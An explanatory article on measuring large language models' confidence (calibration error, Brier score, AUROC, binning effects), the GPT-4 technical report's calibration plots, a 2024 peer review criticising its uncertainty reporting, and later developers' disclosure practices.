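# How well large language models estimate their own confidence, and why reviewers judged the GPT-4 technical report inadequate on it

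## How a language model's confidence is defined and scored

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its confidence is a number or phrase that a reader or another program treats as the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. A confidence of 80% on a diagnosis helps a doctor if about four in five diagnoses given that confidence are right, and it helps more if wrong diagnoses tend to get lower confidence than right ones. A model can meet either requirement without the other, so a study's findings depend a good deal on which score it uses.

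### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works by next-token prediction. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, software picks a token from that distribution, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that this procedure does not give the probability that the whole answer is correct. The model assigns probabilities to continuations of a text, and a very probable continuation can be false.

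Those probabilities come from pre-training. Developers run the network over a very large body of text and, at each position, adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues documents well but does not reliably follow instructions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers (instruction tuning) and then usually apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training makes the assistant more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. People may like an answer even if the probability the assistant gives for it is inaccurate. In *Calibration as a First-Class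 Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue that base models have reasonably trustworthy confidence on multiple-choice questions and that instruction tuning and RLHF damage it even where accuracy improves, citing OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report as evidence.

There are three main ways to get a confidence estimate from a language model. The first is to combine the token probabilities of its answer into a single figure. The second is to ask the model how sure it is, which gives a stated confidence such as "85%" or "fairly certain". The third, sample agreement, is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. The three can disagree, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model may have good token probabilities and poor stated confidence, or the reverse.

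### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It gives 10 of its answers 90% confidence, and 7 of those are correct. It gives the other 10 answers 60% confidence, and 5 of those are correct.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. It takes no account of confidence at all.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition of calibration: among all predictions with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ should be correct. About 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should therefore be correct. Calibration describes a collection of answers, since no single answer can confirm or refute a confidence of 80%. The model in the example is overconfident in both groups, by 20 percentage points in one and 10 in the other. Its average confidence is 75%, but its accuracy is 60%.

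Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of whether the stated percentages match the actual accuracy. The example model discriminates slightly, because 70% of its 90%-confidence answers are right, compared with 50% of its 60%-confidence answers. A user who checked only the 60%-confidence answers would catch five of the eight errors.

Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in calibration. In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked fifteen commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and requested a probability from 0 to 100 with every answer. GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting got 74.9% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 74.5%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 8 percentage points for GPT-5 and 14 for Claude.

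The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the accuracy of the answers given with that confidence on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The example model has two points, at (0.9, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.5), both below the diagonal. As Guo and colleagues warn, the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only three answers in a thousand.

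### Three scores for the same twenty answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. The analyst sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

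Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. In the example, the formula gives half of 0.20 plus half of 0.10, or 0.15. The best possible value is zero.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

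A correct answer given at 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.01 and a wrong one has 0.81, so confident errors raise the score most. The squared errors for the twenty answers add up to 5.1, which gives a Brier score of 5.1/20 = 0.255, where lower is better.

The squaring has a purpose. Suppose the true probability that an answer is correct is $q$, and the model gives $p$. The expected cost is

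$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. With a true probability of 70%, a stated 90% costs 0.25 on average and an honest 70% costs 0.21. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule, and Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, call it strictly proper when the true probability is the only optimum, as it is here. The logarithmic score, which charges the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is strictly proper too. It charges an infinite penalty for putting 0% on something that then occurs.

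Pre-training minimises this logarithmic score token by token, which gives some reason to expect a base model's token probabilities to be well calibrated but doesn't guarantee it. Guo and colleagues found that large image and text classifiers trained on the same score were overconfident. Their explanation was that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can lower the score further just by raising its confidence.

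The same algebra splits the Brier score into parts, as A. H. Murphy showed for weather forecasts in 1973. Let group $k$ hold a share $w_k$ of the answers, all with confidence $p_k$ and with accuracy $q_k$, and let $\bar{y}$ be the overall accuracy. Within each group the average cost is $(p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the remaining step, which is to average over the groups and rewrite the second term:

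$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability, $\sum_k w_k(p_k - q_k)^2$, is the squared calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution, $\sum_k w_k(q_k - \bar{y})^2$, is the variance of accuracy across the groups, so it measures discrimination. Uncertainty, $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, depends only on the fraction of answers that were correct. In the example, the three terms are 0.025, 0.010 and 0.240, so the score is 0.025 − 0.010 + 0.240 = 0.255. Nearly all of it comes from the accuracy of the answers rather than the confidence.

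The identity is exact when every answer in a group has the same confidence, but only approximate when an analyst bins nearby values together. With ten bins, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that the value computed from the three terms differed from the actual Brier score of stated confidence by 0.003 to 0.006.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins.

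$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{correct}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{correct}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

Pairing each of twelve correct answers with each of eight wrong ones gives 96 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 35 pairs and the lower in 15. The other 46 are ties, which count half. The score is therefore 58/96, or about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The treatment of ties matters because models tend to state few distinct confidence values. Alves and Vermeersch asked a small model to score its own answers and got only 8 different values across 10,705 answers.

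### Why one score is not enough

A hypothetical model gives the same twenty answers as the original but assigns 60% confidence to each. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, so its ECE is 0 and its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly better than the original model's. Its AUROC is 0.5 because it never ranks one answer above another. It beats the original on ECE and Brier score, even though its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

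The table adds two more cases. All four have the same twenty answers and the same 60% accuracy.

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on ten (7 correct), 60% on ten (5 correct) | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 |
| 60% on all twenty | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 70% on the first ten, 50% on the other ten | 0 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 58% on every correct answer, 54% on every wrong one | 0.47 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

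Replacing the original model's 90% and 60% with 70% and 50% corrects its calibration but does not change its AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. The model with 58% and 54% has by far the worst ECE of the four, but it would be the most useful to anyone who knew to set the cut-off at 56%.

Alves and Vermeersch had a 2-billion-parameter model answer questions, almost all from a single reading-comprehension dataset, and about 81% of the answers were correct. They then compared several confidence scores. A constant score equal to the overall accuracy gets an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. The model's own written score had an ECE of 0.07, a Brier score of 0.15 and an AUROC close to chance. A small classifier that they trained on the model's internal state had an ECE of 0.22, a Brier score of 0.16 and an AUROC of about 0.88. The classifier had the worst ECE of the three, and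 the Brier scores were nearly equal. But when they accepted every answer with a score above 0.5, the answers accepted using the classifier were 95% correct and included about three quarters of all the correct ones. Using the model's own score, they accepted nearly every answer, and 82% of those were correct.

A model that reports the same confidence for every answer can have a low ECE even if that confidence does not closely match its accuracy. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence yields a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of only 0.05.

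Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it stays the same when a model inflates all its confidences by the same amount. Alves and Vermeersch answer, in effect, that a developer can correct inflated numbers afterwards with a simple remapping, but no remapping that keeps the order of the answers can improve discrimination. The second argument looks stronger when a developer has graded answers to fit the remapping on. But a patient who reads "95%" on a screen can't remap it, so the number itself has to be right. Either way, a study needs at least one measure of each property. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both ECE and AUROC for this reason.

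### The effect of the bins, and of accuracy

ECE also depends on a choice that the analyst makes. Take again the model that gives 58% to correct answers and 54% to wrong ones. With twenty bins of equal width, the two values fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.47. With ten bins, both fall between 50% and 60%, the average confidence there is 56.4% against an accuracy of 60%, and the ECE drops to 0.04. In a wide bin, underconfidence on some answers cancels overconfidence on others. (The original example has an ECE of 0.15 with one bin or two, because its errors all point the same way.)

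Narrow bins, by contrast, make the measurement noisy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives an answer with 80% confidence, and that answer is alone in its bin. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points if the answer is correct and 80 if it is wrong, so the expected gap is 32 points even though the model has no calibration error.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested how much the choice of bins changes the ECE of six recent models. The three most common confidence values made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses, so most bins were nearly empty. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. The same change lowered LLaMA-4-Maverick's ECE from 0.115 to 0.078. With twenty equal-width bins instead of ten, GPT-5.2's ECE rose to 0.102. That is an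 increase of 24% according to their table, though their text says about 13%. If one paper reports an ECE of 0.05 and another reports 0.08, the difference may therefore come only from how they binned the answers.

Reliability diagrams also depend on the choice of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew them for 86 days of rain forecasts at Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different results with 9, 10 and 11 bins. They propose an algorithm that chooses the bins from the data, requiring only that accuracy never fall as confidence rises.

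The Brier score avoids bins, but it mixes confidence with accuracy. Its uncertainty term is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%, so a more accurate model usually gets a better score even if its confidence carries no information. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* therefore treats that term as comparable only within one model and one dataset. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, with accuracies of 76.0% and 82.7%. If each model had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence, Claude would have scored 0.182 and Gemini 0.143. Claude's actual confidence improved on that baseline by 0.079 and Gemini's by 0.040, even though their Brier scores were the same.

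The baseline in that study is random guessing on four options with 25% confidence each time, which scores 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse, but the comparison needs care because a guesser is wrong so consistently that its uncertainty term is low. Claude Opus 4.1, with 67.3% accuracy, scored 0.191, slightly worse than the baseline. Its confidence still carried information, since stating a constant 67.3% would have scored 0.220. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 55.3% accuracy, scored 0.367, worse than both the baseline and a constant confidence equal to its accuracy.

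### What the confidence is about

All these scores need two inputs for each answer, a confidence and a verdict of correct or wrong. Both can be slippery.

A language model's confidence can refer to a particular answer or to the question as a whole. Models pick tokens with some randomness, so a model may solve the same problem in six attempts out of ten. The ideal confidence for the question is then 60%, while the ideal for a single answer is 100% if it is correct and 0% if it is wrong. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected Brier scores under the two definitions differ by exactly the variance in correctness between attempts, which is 0.24 in this example. Most research uses answer-level confidence, which is also what a user with only one answer needs. Question-level confidence is better suited to decisions such as how many attempts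 to make.

Low confidence can have two causes. One is ambiguity in the question. "What is the right dose of paracetamol?", for example, has no single answer until someone gives the patient's age and weight. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and further training cannot remove it. The other cause is missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. One question in *Confidence Bench* asked for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026, which is a definite fact that a model has almost no way of determining. ECE, the Brier score and AUROC do not distinguish between the two causes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend declining to answer when the question is ambiguous, and looking up the answer or training the model further when knowledge is missing. For an ambiguous medical question, asking the user for the missing detail seems a better first step than declining.

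Confidence is harder to measure from token probabilities in free text than on multiple-choice tests, which fix in advance what counts as the answer. A free-text answer can be worded correctly in many ways, so the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence in the content. Long answers also contain many tokens that are irrelevant to the question. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged token probabilities over the short answer field alone, the AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.64 when they averaged over everything the model had written. Semantic entropy, a measure based on grouping repeated answers by meaning, is one attempt to account for differences in wording.

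"Correct" becomes just as hard to define. Alves and Vermeersch counted a reading-comprehension answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or scored at least 0.8 against it on a word-matching measure. A different threshold would have changed the model's measured accuracy, and therefore its calibration, on the same answers. Longer replies can also be partly correct. A reply to a patient about a new medicine might make five statements, four of them true and one with the wrong dose. A grader who has to score that reply as 1 or 0 must either ignore the wrong dose or give no credit for the four true statements. A single confidence figure for the whole reply also does not show the patient which statement to check.

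## What the GPT-4 report measured and what its reviewers found missing

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with two documents. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers the model's performance on exams and benchmarks. The *GPT-4 System Card*, which follows the report's appendices in the same file, covers the risks OpenAI looked for and what it did about them. Together they contain one measurement of confidence, which is a pair of reliability diagrams, and a few paragraphs on how far people should trust what the model writes.

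OpenAI disclosed very little about how it built GPT-4, beyond saying that it pre-trained the model on public and licensed data and then applied RLHF. Citing competition and safety, it gave no further details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a scorecard of what the company disclosed about GPT-4, gives it no points for the licence status of its training data. Without these details, nobody outside the company can trace the cause of the training effect on confidence shown in the diagrams.

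### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI warns in the report's limitations section that GPT-4 can be "confidently wrong" and may fail to check its work where a mistake is likely. The company adds that the base model was highly calibrated and that post-training made its calibration worse.

The evidence comes from a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 academic and professional subjects. For each question, OpenAI took the probability the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D. It used these probabilities to draw one reliability diagram for the base model and one for the post-trained model. The base model's ECE was 0.007 and the post-trained model's was 0.074, about ten times as high.

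A loss of accuracy probably doesn't explain the change. OpenAI reports that the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams it tried. This evidence is indirect, because the plots use MMLU questions instead, but it suggests that post-training changed the probabilities far more than it changed the answers.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) later found a similar pattern in open models. It compares three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version trained further on people's preferences between answers. Only the last was significantly miscalibrated, and it was the only one whose final training stage did not use a proper scoring rule.

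The GPT-4 report does not identify the questions in the MMLU subset used for OpenAI's calibration plots, or give their number. It includes the ECE but no Brier score or AUROC, so a reader can't tell how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities are also for the answer letters of multiple-choice questions, while someone who asks GPT-4 a question in a chat window gets prose with no probability attached.

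### Why the plots may understate overconfidence

Researchers more commonly measure calibration on multiple-choice questions using only the probability of the option the model chose. OpenAI used the probabilities of all four options, so three quarters of the probabilities behind its plots belong to options the model did not choose. Including these can make the calibration error look smaller.

Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly, and always assigns a probability of 94% to the option it chooses and 2% to each of the others. One of the other three options is correct in the remaining 30% of cases, so each of them is correct 10% of the time on average.

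| Option | Probability given | How often correct | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's choice | 94% | 70% | 24 points |
| Each of the other three | 2% | 10% | 8 points |

The same model giving the same answers has an ECE of 0.24 when measured on its choices and 0.12 when measured over all the options. The second figure is a quarter of 0.24 plus three quarters of 0.08.

The factor of two follows from the arithmetic of probabilities. The four probabilities add up to 1, and exactly one option is correct. If the model overstates its choice by $g$, it must understate the other three by $g$ in total. When all three are too low, and none of them shares a bin with the choices, the error over all four options is

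$$\text{ECE}_{\text{all options}} = \frac{g + g}{4} = \frac{g}{2}$$

If GPT-4's errors followed this pattern, an ECE of 0.074 would mean that the post-trained model was overconfident by about 15 percentage points in the answers it chose. The report does not show whether they did. A model could instead give its choice 70% and be right 70% of the time, but give one runner-up 28% and the other two options 1% each when each of the three is correct 10% of the time. Its ECE would be 0 on its choices and 0.09 over all options. Converting the pooled figure into an error for GPT-4's chosen answers therefore requires the underlying probabilities.

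The comparison between the two versions is more reliable than either number alone, because OpenAI evaluated both the same way. The difference of 0.067 is also larger than the shifts of up to about 0.04 that Dai and Wang found for recent models by changing only the bins.

### Hallucination scores and hedging

The system card deals with a related problem, hallucination, which is the production of false or unsupported statements. OpenAI tested two kinds. In open-domain hallucination, the model states something false about the world. In closed-domain hallucination, the model is told to use only a given text, such as an article to summarise, but adds things the text does not contain. To test open-domain hallucination, OpenAI collected real outputs that had been flagged as false, prepared factual versions where it could, and compared new answers with them. To test the closed-domain kind, it used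 both human graders and GPT-4 itself to grade answers. The released GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones.

These scores show that GPT-4 made fewer errors than its predecessor, but they don't help a user find the errors that remain. OpenAI points out that hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful. A user checks the model on a familiar subject, finds it reliable, and then trusts it on an unfamiliar one.

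OpenAI lists hedging language in GPT-4's answers among its existing protections against overreliance (excessive trust in the model). But it also reports early studies suggesting that this "epistemic humility may inadvertently foster overreliance", because users come to trust the model's cautious manner. It adds that the model does not always admit its limitations accurately, and that users may stop noticing the hedges over time.

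OpenAI gives no details of those studies, so the remark is a plausible hypothesis with some unpublished support. If a model hedges often, readers may assume that any sentence without a hedge is safe. That assumption is only as reliable as the match between hedges and errors, and OpenAI did not report whether GPT-4 hedged more on its wrong answers than on its right ones. The system card does mention that an early version hedged excessively after RLHF. A warning on nearly every answer, like a constant confidence of 60%, doesn't help readers tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

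### Twelve reviewers, six countries

OpenAI published the GPT-4 report without peer review, in which independent experts criticise a paper before a journal accepts it. In *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card*, Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues (2024) reviewed it after publication, with a particular interest in healthcare. They downloaded the report on 22 March 2023, about a week after its release, and sent it to a panel.

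Twelve people from six countries on four continents reviewed the GPT-4 report. Their fields included AI, language processing, public health, law, policy, social science, healthcare research and bioethics. Each read the report alone, using a list of criteria drawn partly from earlier guidance on medical prediction models, and could comment on anything. The group then sorted the comments into categories, and every reviewer looked over the final version. Gallifant and colleagues state that they left no comment out, but do not say how many reviewers made each one. The panel worked mainly from OpenAI's own documents and reports no tests of the model.

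The reviewers praised OpenAI for investing considerable time and money in transparency. The company had tested GPT-4 on many exams and languages and written up the results readably, though nobody had required it to. The reviewers also thought the system card's list of risks and how to evaluate them could guide hospitals and others who test the model locally.

Their criticisms covered training data, privacy, intellectual property, the lack of outside oversight and the mostly Western backgrounds of the people who had tested the model. On confidence they made four complaints:

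- GPT-4 gives users no estimate of confidence with each answer. It performs better on some subjects than others, but users will take every answer in the same way.
- OpenAI made only a limited effort to quantify the uncertainty in the model's responses.
- Multiple-choice exams do not resemble the way people use the model, which is often to get short answers to questions.
- The model does not show the sources behind an answer or explain how it reached it, so users have trouble checking anything doubtful.

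The reviewers concluded that anyone planning to use GPT-4 in healthcare should think carefully before deploying it. They recommended that developers design standards of confidence before language models are used in high-risk settings, and that researchers find new ways to quantify uncertainty. They also asked for a way to scrutinise the sources a model uses, systematic monitoring of models after release, a framework for accountability and a process for reviewing industry research.

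The recommendation on standards is the most relevant one here, but it lacks detail. The reviewers do not propose a maximum calibration error, or say what kind of confidence a standard should cover or on which questions a developer should measure it. These details matter because the model in the pooled-options example would meet a rule that "ECE must be below 0.15" if the developer counted all four options, but fail it if the developer counted only the chosen ones.

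### How far the criticism holds

OpenAI's report has two calibration plots, so the reviewers' claim in their abstract that it "lacks confidence and uncertainty estimations" is literally false. Their descriptions of the estimations as "inadequate", also in the abstract, and of the effort as "limited", in the body of the review, are easier to defend.

The bigger weakness is that the reviewers' section on confidence never discusses the plots, the best evidence they had. OpenAI had measured its own model and found that the version it was about to release was far worse calibrated than the one it started from. Elsewhere, the reviewers say that RLHF substantially affects accuracy and is sometimes harmful, citing a Microsoft paper. That paper also measured GPT-4's calibration on medical exam questions, but the reviewers don't report the result.

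The complaint that GPT-4 gives no confidence estimate with each answer is still valid, but it applies to the product, because no technical report could supply one for an answer the model has yet to give. A nurse who asks GPT-4 about a drug interaction cannot see the probabilities behind a calibration plot, and could not tell from a low average error whether that answer is wrong.

Showing users a number probably would not have been enough, though. The example model above would have displayed 94% next to answers that were right 70% of the time, and a user might have been better off without that number. The reviewers needed to make their recommendation more exact by saying that a model should give its confidence with each answer, and that someone should first have checked that confidence on similar questions.

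The reviewers' objection to multiple-choice tests is correct about confidence, which the report measured only with multiple-choice questions, but it is partly unfair as a description of the whole report. OpenAI also used exams with free-response questions and ran nine internal evaluations of factual accuracy. In another test, human raters compared GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers to 5,214 prompts that people had submitted to ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. The raters didn't know which model had written which answer, and they preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of the prompts.

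Sources, which the reviewers found lacking, would let users check an answer in a way that a confidence score such as "85%" does not. A doctor, for example, can open a cited guideline and see whether it supports the answer. But a language model without a search tool keeps no list of the documents behind a given sentence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat attribution, which means tracing an answer to its training examples, as a complement to calibration, and they consider its methods less mature. The reviewers were right that users had little to check, but OpenAI could not have fixed this simply by disclosing more.

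Gallifant and colleagues object that OpenAI kept changing GPT-4 without public version numbers or a record of the changes, which makes the model hard to audit. They don't connect this with confidence, but the calibration plots make the objection much stronger. If one round of training can multiply the calibration error by ten, a hospital that measures a model's calibration in March can't assume that the result still holds after an update in June.

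OpenAI and its reviewers largely agreed about high-risk use. OpenAI advised great care in high-stakes settings and suggested having a human review the output, giving the model extra context, or avoiding such uses. Its own results supported this advice, as GPT-4 scored 75% on the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, a set of questions that doctors use to test themselves. With a quarter of the answers wrong and no signal to show which, a human reviewer would have to check all of them.

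The reviewers acknowledged the warning but pointed out that companies were already pursuing medical uses. They cited a 20 March 2023 announcement by Microsoft and its subsidiary Nuance of an automated system for clinical notes, and an April report that Microsoft and Epic, a maker of medical-record software, planned to use GPT-4 to look for trends in patient records.

### Microsoft's test on medical licensing questions

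Within weeks of GPT-4's release, the Microsoft paper that the reviewers cited supplied some of the missing information. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the three-part exam that doctors must pass to practise there. Four of the five authors worked at Microsoft and the fifth at OpenAI. They bought two official sets, of 2,173 and 376 questions.

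Their prompt ended just before the letter of the answer, so the model's next token had to supply it. They also used a setting that adds the same large bonus to every valid letter's score, which makes any other reply extremely unlikely without changing the letters' probabilities relative to one another. This is a clean way to get a probability for every option, but it also stops the model from declining to answer or asking for more information.

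The calibration test used the probability of the option the model selected, so pooling does not affect the result. In the group of answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were correct. For GPT-3.5, only 55% of answers with a similar probability were correct.

GPT-3.5 answered 49% to 59% of the questions correctly, depending on the question set and the prompt. The answers it gave with about 0.96 confidence were no more reliable than its answers in general, so a user could learn almost nothing from its high confidence. GPT-4 answered 84% to 87% of the questions correctly overall, and 93% of those where it was most confident. Its confidence was therefore somewhat informative, as well as closer to its actual accuracy.

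Even so, GPT-4 was wrong on 7% of those answers, where its probabilities implied 4%. That is about 70 errors per thousand answers instead of 40. Whether the difference is tolerable depends on the consequences of an error, which can't be learned from an exam question.

OpenAI's plots suggest that the base model should be well calibrated and the released model less so. Nori and colleagues had access to both, so it matters which version their calibration result describes. They call the base model "GPT-4-base" and the text-only form of the released model "GPT-4". They report the calibration result for "GPT-4", which means it describes a post-trained model.

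That does not contradict OpenAI's finding. The questions were different, and Nori and colleagues measured calibration on the chosen options, while OpenAI measured it on all four. The 0.96 figure also describes a single group of answers, while OpenAI's 0.074 averages over every level of probability. A model can be only slightly overconfident at the top of the scale and much further off in the middle. Nori and colleagues did not plot the base model's calibration, so their work doesn't show whether post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse on medical questions. They did find that post-training reduced accuracy somewhat, with the base model scoring about 3% to 5% higher than the released one across their medical datasets. OpenAI had found no average difference on its own exams.

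The exam questions also limit what the result can show, because about one in seven referred to an image, such as a photograph or a graph, that the text-only model never received. One question described a man who had had heartburn for ten years and relied on a photograph of his oesophagus. GPT-4 picked the right answer from his history alone. When the researchers asked why, it gave a fluent explanation, and it discussed the missing photograph only after they brought it up. In the larger set, it scored 68% to 70% on image questions and 86% to 90% on questions with text only. Its confidence should have been lower on the image questions, but the paper does not report calibration for them separately.

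The other possible problem is leakage, meaning that GPT-4 may have seen the exam questions during training. It could then be confident and correct by recalling them, and its calibration on new patients might be worse. Nori and colleagues tried to get the model to reproduce the questions from memory and found no sign that it could, although the same method did work on some well-known public datasets. The questions were also behind a paywall. They acknowledge that failing to find memorization makes leakage less likely but doesn't rule it out.

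They suggest that calibration may improve as models get larger. Two models are weak evidence for that, particularly as OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4's training differed from GPT-3.5's. They also state that they could measure calibration only on multiple-choice questions, and that measuring it for long answers remained an open research problem. This test therefore did not answer the reviewers' strongest objection, that nobody had shown GPT-4's confidence to be reliable in the kind of answers people would actually read.

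### What developers have reported since

The GPT-4 report has gaps, but it disclosed more about calibration than the documents for many later models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports and model cards for nine releases from seven developers: GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemma 3, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. They found that all nine include results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration results, and they single out the GPT-4 report as an earlier exception.

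They describe their search as an illustration rather than a complete survey, and acknowledge they may have missed isolated cases. The search also does not cover the newest models, so it does not show what OpenAI disclosed for GPT-6 Astra or what Anthropic disclosed for Claude Opus 5.5.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense blame the omission on convention. Most benchmarks already mark each answer as right or wrong, so a developer would only have to record a confidence for each answer and add a column to the results table. That seems right for token probabilities on a multiple-choice test, but a little too optimistic for stated confidence. As they acknowledge, stated confidence depends on how the prompt is worded, and benchmarks have no standard format for it. Figures from two companies could therefore not be comparable even if both reported them.

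Hallucination rates, like those in the GPT-4 system card, and abstention rates are partial substitutes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its developer then trains it to decline when it is unsure. It now declines 15 of the questions, 5 that it had got right and 10 that it had got wrong, and answers the other 85 as before.

The share of questions with a wrong answer falls from 20% to 10%, and the accuracy of the answers the model still gives rises from 80% to 88%. This is a real gain, and it came from a kind of confidence estimate, since declining signals that confidence is below some cut-off. But the user learns only which side of the cut-off an answer fell on, and can't tell which 10 of the 85 remaining answers are wrong. A hospital that needed 98% accuracy before acting without a human check could not get it from this model. A graded confidence score with good discrimination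 might let the hospital pick out a smaller set of answers that met the requirement.

Benchmark scoring also discourages models from abstaining. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Under that rule, the model in the example would drop from 80 points to 75 by declining, even though it had become safer to use. If the benchmark deducted one point for each wrong answer, the model's score would rise from 60 to 65. Kalai and colleagues recommend scoring that penalises confident errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want a separate calibration score beside every benchmark result, and they want reviewers of papers to treat its absence as a flaw in the method. The two proposals are compatible, but the separate score has the advantage of showing whether a change in the total came from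 knowing more or from declining more often.

Outsiders can make up for some of the missing disclosure. Six of the nine releases are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so researchers can read their token probabilities. They can also prompt commercial models to state their confidence, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues did with fifteen of them in *Confidence Bench*. But with a commercial model they generally cannot repeat the comparison OpenAI published in 2023, because it requires the base model, and companies seldom let outsiders use one. Nori and colleagues could test GPT-4-base only because they were given access to it.

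## Confidence from token probabilities

Developers can estimate a language model's confidence with the least computation by using the probabilities it already computes as it writes. This is simple for a multiple-choice question, but a written answer requires more steps and the result is harder to interpret.

### From raw scores to an option letter

At each position, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

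$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

Suppose a model is given a four-option question and assigns the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 6%, 54%, 12% and 8%. The other 20% goes to tokens such as "The" that might begin a reply in a different form. Dividing each letter's probability by their total of 80% raises B from 54% to 67.5%.

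In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested this small correction on five open-weight models and seven benchmarks. It raised Gemma-3-4B's average AUROC from 0.54, barely above chance, to 0.75, but left GLM-4-9B's unchanged at 0.79. A likely reason for the difference is that the uncorrected probability partly reflects how often a model starts its reply with something other than the answer.

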